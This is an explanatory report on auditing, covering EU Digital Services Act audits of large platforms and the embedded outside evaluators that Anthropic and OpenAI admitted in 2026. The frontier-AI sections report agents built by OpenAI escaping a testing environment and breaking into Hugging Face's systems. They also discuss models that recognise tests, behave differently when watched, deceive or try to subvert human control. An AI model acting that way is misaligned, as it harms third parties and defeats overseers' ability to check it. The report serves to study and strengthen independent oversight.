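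Gender Shades counted mislabelled faces, but there is no agreed way to measure damage to public debate, and no agreed level at which it becomes unlawful. The lack of an agreed level is a problem even for risks that can be measured. If one in every 1,000 videos in teenagers' feeds promoted extreme dieting, a teenager who watched 200 videos a day would see about six such videos a month. The Act does not specify whether six is too many, or how far the platform must reduce the number.

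The Commission's auditing regulation requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but sets no thresholds, according to Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Beyond the Checkbox*, also notes that small choices, such as how long a test account stays logged in, can change the conclusion about how an algorithm behaves.

Auditors now have a firmer standard for the protection of minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which platforms can no longer rely on users stating their own age, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Under the guidelines, platforms should also turn off location tracking and camera access by default. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors default settings to check, which is far easier than checking an effect on well-being.

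### What the auditors reported

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of the reports, as Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. A second round followed in late 2025. The third began to appear in November 2026, but some platforms had not published their reports by 1 December, so the second round is the latest with complete figures.

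KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 services that had published reports by December 2025. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how people view the audit system. It counted 19 negative overall opinions. The live-video pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either.

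The opinions on individual duties were far more favourable than the overall opinions: 79% were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. These results are compatible because failing one duty is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. A service with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each has about a 95% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies.

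The average for all duties also leaves out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion. These cases are common for the duties that matter most to users' safety. The table gives KPMG's results for four duties, in per cent:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19 | 19 | 43 | 19 |
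| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 52 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Assess systemic risks | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Take measures against those risks | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

The first duty in the table had the worst results, and its share of negative opinions had risen from 15% the year before. Auditors also often criticised platforms for handling complaints late, failing to suspend people who repeatedly misused the service, and publishing incomplete statistics on moderation. No service received a negative opinion on its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and rank what people see. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of services had received one, depending on the duty.

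Comparisons between platforms need care. X received a negative overall opinion without a negative opinion on any single duty, because its auditor gave weight to the Commission's open investigations. Facebook and Instagram's auditor gave no overall opinion because of similar investigations. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative opinions in 2024 and had the highest share of them in 2025. But its auditor judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted each verdict once for every duty in the article, which can exaggerate a single failure.

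The reports published so far in the third round concentrate on children. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the Commission's guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

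### Do the auditors check documents or behaviour?

The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than past financial accounts. It allows them to inspect records and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat a procedure themselves. They can use these techniques to test a control or to test results directly. For reports of illegal content, an auditor testing a control might check whether the software prompts moderators to notify the person who made the report. In a direct ("substantive") test, the auditor might take 200 reports and count how many of the people who made them were notified on time.

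Critics argue that these methods suit financial accounts better than algorithms, because an approval procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow, while a feed changes with every user. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors tested the same duties in different ways and lacked methods for assessing how complex algorithms behave. A company's records can also be wrong about its own system. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

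DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises the auditors for limited testing and a surprising reluctance to test recommender systems. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined 19 audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms' tools for labelling paid posts. Auditors interpreted the duty differently but judged all eight platforms compliant.

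Albert found that the first auditors assessed systemic risks mostly by checking whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, at least three auditors told platforms to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one.

Auditors can reasonably respond that they are checking compliance with a law, much of which concerns procedure. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risks partly to ambiguous wording, and asks for more guidance. An auditor who declared a feed too harmful would have to set the limit themselves. The claim that auditors only read paperwork is also too strong, because KPMG reports that in the second round they never relied on controls alone when they examined recommender systems.

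This defence works better for some duties than for others. Records are the right evidence of whether a platform sent notices on time, and auditors who examined them gave many negative opinions. Records are also enough to check that a platform assessed its risks. But the Act requires measures against those risks to be effective, and no auditor can judge that without finding out what happened after the platform introduced them. The platforms' own assessments may not help much. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three years of them in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) and concluded that they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

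### Auditors who withhold an opinion

An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on systemic-risk duties because the Commission was investigating them.

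The stated reason is weak, because an auditor can always limit an opinion to the evidence it has examined. FTI did this in its first audit of X. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. FTI's negative opinions on those duties were the only ones in that round. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission was investigating it and might disagree with FTI.

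X then replaced FTI with BDO, which addressed its *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) to the company's directors. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X's change removed its one critical opinion on systemic risk, while Pornhub kept its auditor and received a second negative opinion on minors. Changing auditors is not in itself suspicious, and some EU audit rules require it at intervals.

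### Six ways to test a teenager's feed

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) argues that a regulator needs evidence about a platform's policies, its processes and their outcomes. DSA auditors have mostly concentrated on policies and processes. The Institute describes six technical methods that a regulator could add. These could help an auditor find out, for example, whether a video feed shows teenagers content that promotes extreme dieting.

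In a *code audit*, the auditor reads the feed's source code, or a plain-English description of each step the code performs. This could prove that the system has no filter for younger users, or that its designers made it maximise viewing time, but not how many dieting videos teenagers receive. A feed that promotes anorexia usually does so because of how its code interacts with millions of videos and users' habits, not because of an explicit instruction. Code audits work best on small, self-contained systems. In one of the Institute's examples, reviewers of DNA-matching software discovered an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

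A *user survey* would be a cheap way to start. If 600 of 2,000 teenagers recalled seeing such videos in the past month, the auditor would have good reason to investigate further. But people forget, or give the answer they think the interviewer wants. A teenager may also not remember whether a video came from the feed, a search or a friend, so the survey could not prove that the algorithm was responsible.

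The auditor could also write a program that copies what appears on the platform's pages. Such a *scraping audit* might show that 40 of the first 200 search results for "weight loss" promote fasting. It is much less informative about a personalised feed, because the program can usually access only public pages or the view from a single account. The auditor also cannot tell from the copied pages whether a harmful video is there because moderators missed it or because the recommender promoted it. Small changes to the page layout can break the program.

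An *API audit* collects data through an interface that the platform provides for other software. A public interface might give the number of posts that mention a diet but not the ages of the people who saw them. A regulator with legal powers could demand an interface that includes those ages. If under-18s had watched 2 billion videos in a month and 3 million of these promoted extreme dieting, the auditor would know the share was 0.15%. No other method could measure the total so directly. The figure would still depend on the platform's honesty and on its age records, which would miss any teenager who had claimed to be an adult.

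In a *sock-puppet audit*, the auditor creates fake users. Suppose 50 accounts give their age as 13 and another 50 as 25, and a program makes them all behave identically. If dieting videos make up 3% of what the younger accounts see and 1% of what the older ones see, the stated age is the likely cause, as long as the gap is too large to be chance. When testing for chance, the auditor should treat the 100 accounts, rather than the thousands of videos, as the independent observations, because one early recommendation can influence everything an account sees afterwards. The audit could show that the feed treats younger accounts worse, but not how often real teenagers have this experience, because the programs only imitate them. Solarova and colleagues want DSA auditors to adopt this method and outline a test of whether platforms profile minors to target advertisements at them.

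Finally, in a *crowd-sourced audit*, real people report what they see or install a browser extension that records it. With 500 teenage volunteers, an auditor could establish what their feeds contained. But volunteers may differ from other teenagers, and the auditor could not easily separate the effects of the feed's algorithm from those of the volunteers' habits. By 2021, researchers had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers, which is a serious gap for apps that people use mainly on their phones.

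An auditor would need at least two methods to determine whether a platform's feed exposes teenagers to harmful content. Platform data or volunteers could show how much of this content teenagers see, and sock puppet accounts could test whether the feed is the cause.

### Reading X's code

Code audits of recommender systems are rare because companies keep the code secret. X voluntarily published much of its own in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer, whose 13 dead ends in this code appeared earlier, sorted its components into four classes according to how much an outsider can learn:

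| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | How much a predicted reply counts compared with a predicted like |
| III. Interface only | That another system makes a decision, but not how | X's language model, Grok, labels a post as spam or violent |
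| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

They could follow a post through most of the process. When someone opens the main feed, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A model outside the public code then predicts how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it or engage with it in other ways, 15 in all. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

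score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

All the weights in X's public code are zero. X sets the real weights elsewhere, and they can change which post ranks first. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both weights are 1, A ranks first with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as a document published with the 2023 code indicated, B ranks first with 0.86 to A's 0.37. Without the current weights, an auditor cannot tell what kind of engagement X rewards.

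The released code shows that X no longer applies the boosts it gave in 2023 to people who paid for a blue checkmark, which multiplied their scores by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status, however, so payment may still affect reach by an unknown amount. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Nothing in the release contradicts this, but services outside the release could also use the label.

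The code contains filters that remove posts Grok has labelled as gore, adult content or violence. They are off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether X has switched them on or how Grok applies the labels. A code audit can therefore show that the filters exist, but not that they protect users.

Bekavac and Mayer also had to determine which code was still in use. They found references to 36 missing settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. An auditor who skipped this check would have reported gaps in a system that X had already replaced. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the working code matches what X runs. The study did not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

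### Researchers' right to data

Some of the missing information may become available under Article 40 of the Act, which lets approved researchers request non-public data they need to study systemic risks. They must belong to a recognised research institution and meet strict criteria. In July 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests and launched an online portal where researchers can apply and deal with platforms and national regulators. The Act neither mentions source code nor excludes it, so Bekavac and Mayer present their list of gaps as specific requests researchers could make.

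Platforms have restricted other routes to data. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that researchers who scrape websites have faced legal challenges in some countries, and that there are concerns about whether scraping violates platforms' terms. Audits have done little to expose barriers to research. No platform received a negative opinion on data access in the reports of late 2025, but KPMG notes that auditors had done limited testing and that investigations were under way. In some cases auditors had nothing to test. For example, Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) states that parts of the data-access duty did not apply because no regulator had sent the company a request.

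Within weeks, the Commission reached a different result for X, fining the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches. These concerned researchers' access to data, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and the misleading design of the blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity but required only a subscription.

### The Commission's decisions in 2025 and 2026

The fine on X, the first under the Act, concerned transparency and design. The Commission was still investigating X's duties on systemic risk. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations and closed three, one with this fine and two with binding commitments. In one of those two, TikTok promised to label advertisements more clearly and improve its public archive of them.

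X has since begun to comply while contesting the fine. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the attempt to overturn the fine.

Also in July, the Commission acted on duties on which auditors had often given no opinion. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission found both apps broke the rules through addictive features, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations. Two weeks later, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from risks such as cyberbullying and predatory behaviour, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate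 Digital Services Act* (2026). In the 2025 audits, auditors had given no opinion on the protection of minors for several social networks because of the Commission's investigations.

Neither case had led to a fine by early December 2026. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines under the Act at €870 million, of which 86% were against the Chinese shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu. AliExpress was fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

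On 4 December the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the Act has worked, as part of a review due by November 2027. The review will cover how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement. The Commission could also use it to settle whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation, a question it had not formally addressed when X changed auditors.

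## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

The European Commission can fine a large platform that withholds data from researchers. But the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly given auditors access through private agreements. In autumn 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to give outside evaluators workspace, equipment and access to internal systems.

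In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" so they could check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Earlier in the year, autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

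### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members work on company equipment and can use internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". The table compares three of the arrangements. "Alignment" here means how far a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

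| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
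| Company's control over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information | Redaction of non-public information, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire analyses the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared this to contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

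These arrangements are not clearly either commissioned or independent audits. OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends, but Transluce takes no payment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

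OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, since publishing that would not help anyone attack the company.

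Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like".

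### What a redacted report can tell readers

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier arrangement, in which the three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

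The next reviews drew on far more information, and Anthropic used its right to redact. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, a concern because models that help build their successors could advance faster than people can check them. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

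METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review revealed a disagreement that readers could not have discovered themselves. They still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

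### Outputs, weights and records

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can prove with one example that it is capable of something harmful, but proving that it is safe is much harder. If an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below about 0.1% (the standard approximation for the upper 95% limit is 3 ÷ 3,000). A service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

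With access to a model's weights, an auditor can run the model without the company's filters, retrain it to test for hidden abilities, and study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This can reveal a dangerous ability that the filters normally conceal, or signs that the model represents a statement as false while asserting it. The weights do not show where the company uses the model, who can access it, or what happened during training.

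Evaluators need records to answer those questions. Training data can show whether the developer rewarded a model for deceiving people or trained it on the questions later used to test it. Logs can show what the model did when employees used it, and minutes and emails can show whether managers followed the company's safety policy. Records can be incomplete or wrong, so evaluators also want to interview staff. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

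Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. An outsider with access only to a public model could work on the second question. Answering the first and third requires records from inside the company. Answering the fourth requires the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which developers may hide or summarise for ordinary users.

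### The case against relying on outputs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. And models may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a professional interest in this conclusion, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

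Experiments offer some support for giving outside evaluators more than API access. In one "auditing game", researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both, the result does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. In another study, methods that used a model's activations to detect deception performed only slightly better than methods that used its outputs.

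Testing outputs also has advantages. Gender Shades relied entirely on outputs, and other people could repeat its test. Only a few organisations can work inside a company, but many can test its public products without its permission. Embedded evaluators are most useful when they concentrate on questions that people outside the company cannot answer.

### How much access, data and computing power?

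In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far access, data and computing power can replace one another in an audit. They simulated auditors with "probes", small neural networks trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it could send, and its size, which stood for computing power. If two combinations of resources gave equally good results, an auditor could in principle exchange one for the other.

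| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from data and computing power |

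A model is a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the previous layer. The researchers first gave the probe the final answer, then the score or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output.

The first result reflects the same sample-size problem as New York City's hiring audits, where chance can hide a real gap between small groups. The auditor needs more answers from the model, and looking inside it does little to help. More complete data could therefore improve those hiring audits, even if vendors kept their code secret.

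For lie detection, by contrast, access to the first available hidden layer mattered a great deal and access to further layers much less, so a company might satisfy an auditor without giving full access. When the probes had to detect kinds of lies that were not in their training data, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such results to negotiate. For instance, a company that will not reveal a model's internals could allow more queries instead. However, the classifiers in the first two tasks had very few inputs (five features in the fairness task), and unlike a real auditor, the researchers knew the right answers. Each result is also a minimum, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments did not include records or interviews, so they provide little evidence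 on whether any number of queries could replace a conversation with the engineer who trained the model.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

Even a thorough audit can produce findings that don't apply to the model a company sells. The company might give the auditor a safer version, or it might update the product the following week without intending to deceive anyone.

Auditors can check that the weights on the company's servers match those they tested by comparing *cryptographic hashes*, short codes calculated from files. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different code, so if the hashes match, the weights are the same. The auditors must make sure the server's hash is genuine, either by supervising the calculation or by using tamper-resistant hardware that signs the result. The hash does not cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model, any of which can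 change its behaviour.

An auditor who has a copy of the model can instead send identical inputs to that copy and to the public service, with randomness turned off. If the service is running a substitute model that answers 5% of inputs differently, the chance of missing it after *n* inputs is 0.95ⁿ, so 59 inputs give a 95% chance of catching it. If the substitute differs on only 1% of inputs, the auditor needs 299 for the same chance. Small differences between computers can also change an answer, so a single mismatch does not prove substitution.

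The company could defeat this check by recognising the auditor's account and sending its requests to the approved model. Auditors can reduce the risk by using ordinary customer accounts. In the second task that Goyal and colleagues studied, the developer attempts a similar deception by reporting an answer that the model gave to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive in that task, but the researchers tested small classifiers, and the method may not work on a modern chatbot.

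None of these checks reveals a model that the auditor does not know about, and companies may use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but cannot publish results about it. Its public report will therefore describe released models, although internal models may pose the more urgent risk.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

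*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how such audits could become routine. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal.

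Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model may pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or lets staff run a more dangerous version internally.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

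| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and a proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Firmer conclusions that also cover risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
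| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of systems and processes | High confidence in conclusions about the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough independently to expose deliberate deception | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company says it never trained a model on users' private conversations. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the training data and ask staff to explain it. At the next, the auditor might inspect samples of the data and interview the engineers separately. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to account for every training run, including any the company had not mentioned. The auditor could do this by tracking how all the company's computing power was used, but nobody yet has a practical and secure way to do that across a large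 developer.

The levels grade the evidence, not the company's safety, so a highly rigorous audit could still conclude that a company is dangerous. Companies may advertise an AAL as a safety rating, much as some vendors in New York presented their bias audits as proof that their tools were unbiased.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described its new arrangements in these terms. METR's position at Anthropic appears closer to AAL-2, because the team has wide access and examines company-level risks. Transluce's six-week review looks more like AAL-1. Both fall far short of AAL-4, since an evaluator whose access depends on the company cannot be sure it has seen everything.

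Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse once the assumptions behind them are no longer true. Auditors would reassess slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. This would suit AI better than the annual audits required by New York and the Digital Services Act, because a developer can release several models in a year.

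### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Banks and many other large companies have an internal audit department that is separate from the people who manage risk. An AI developer could organise its checks the same way, with three groups doing different jobs.

A safety team designs safeguards, tests models and advises on releases. It knows the technology best, but it would be checking its own work if it judged whether those safeguards were good enough. It normally reports to managers who also want to release products.

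Internal auditors check whether the safety team and everyone else followed the company's policies. They do not build or run the safeguards themselves. If a policy requires every new model to pass certain tests before employees can use it, the safety team runs the tests, and the internal auditors compare the test dates with the dates employees gained access. In a well-designed system, the head of internal audit reports to the board of directors, and the chief executive alone cannot dismiss that person or narrow the audit.

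Twitter's ethics team had no such protection when new management dismissed it. SMACTR, the procedure for auditing a product before launch, does not by itself let auditors bypass the managers whose product they criticise, but a direct line to the board would.

Internal auditors would have some advantages over embedded evaluators. They are permanent, can follow up on a recommendation a year later, and should be able to see any record without negotiating for it. They also pose less risk to trade secrets. But they are employees, their reports normally go to the board and not to the public, and the directors may themselves want a quick release.

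Internal and outside auditors can support each other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outside auditors give boards and executives their full reports while publishing shorter or redacted versions. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions there. After Transluce leaves, an internal audit department could check whether managers have acted on the findings.

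### Security and trade secrets

Each additional person with access gives attackers another possible route to a company's models, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

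Evaluators can limit the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation, so that fewer people know each secret. OpenAI's assessors use equipment on its premises, which reduces the need to copy sensitive files elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists hired to try to break into their systems. They propose letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site, or having software summarise it.

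These measures address the security objection better than the trade-secret objection. While writing the report, an evaluator can protect a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research, but publishing the description reveals it to every competitor. Some redaction is therefore reasonable. However, the company decides what counts as a secret, and outsiders cannot check whether it has removed something merely embarrassing. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. That rule would be easier to enforce if a neutral person could read the full text and settle disputes.

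### Access that depends on consent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

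The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is correct. The usual reply is that they can tell the public when a company obstructs them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and Apollo has similar rights. Expelling evaluators would also attract attention. The prospect of bad publicity gives evaluators some influence, but it works best on companies that care about their reputation and cannot force anyone to hand over a document. Close social ties between evaluators and companies are a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

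The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows the weakness of relying on a company's consent after something has gone wrong. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Its reporting requirement covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

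A law could give auditors or regulators a right of access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use this power only in particular circumstances, and the article does not give METR or a university the right to enter a company. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with external auditors or evaluators, and some proposed federal legislation would require audits. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed independent verification in a November 2026 report.

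Voluntary arrangements would keep some advantages even if the law gave evaluators access. A company that invites evaluators in may be more candid with them and can start at once, while a legal duty may encourage it to disclose only the minimum. The two approaches could coexist, as they do in banking, where companies employ internal auditors, hire external ones and answer to supervisors.

### What would evaluators check against?

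Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned during training to pass the test. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop standards if they have to rely on private judgements, so the evidence itself should be public.

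The lack of agreed standards is a stronger objection to certification than to access. Evaluators need an agreed threshold to say that a model is safe enough to release, but not to discover that a company skipped a promised test or that its monitoring leaves gaps. Better access can also help create standards by showing which measurements predict real failures. But if companies redact most of the useful evidence, only a few evaluators will learn from it, and other researchers will struggle to challenge or improve the evaluators' methods. In comments to TechCrunch cited by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

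Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting frontier AI auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. Even with accreditation or registration, the overseers would still have to decide what a good safety audit contains, as with hiring audits. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum has made a start with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it works under.

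## How audit findings reach the public

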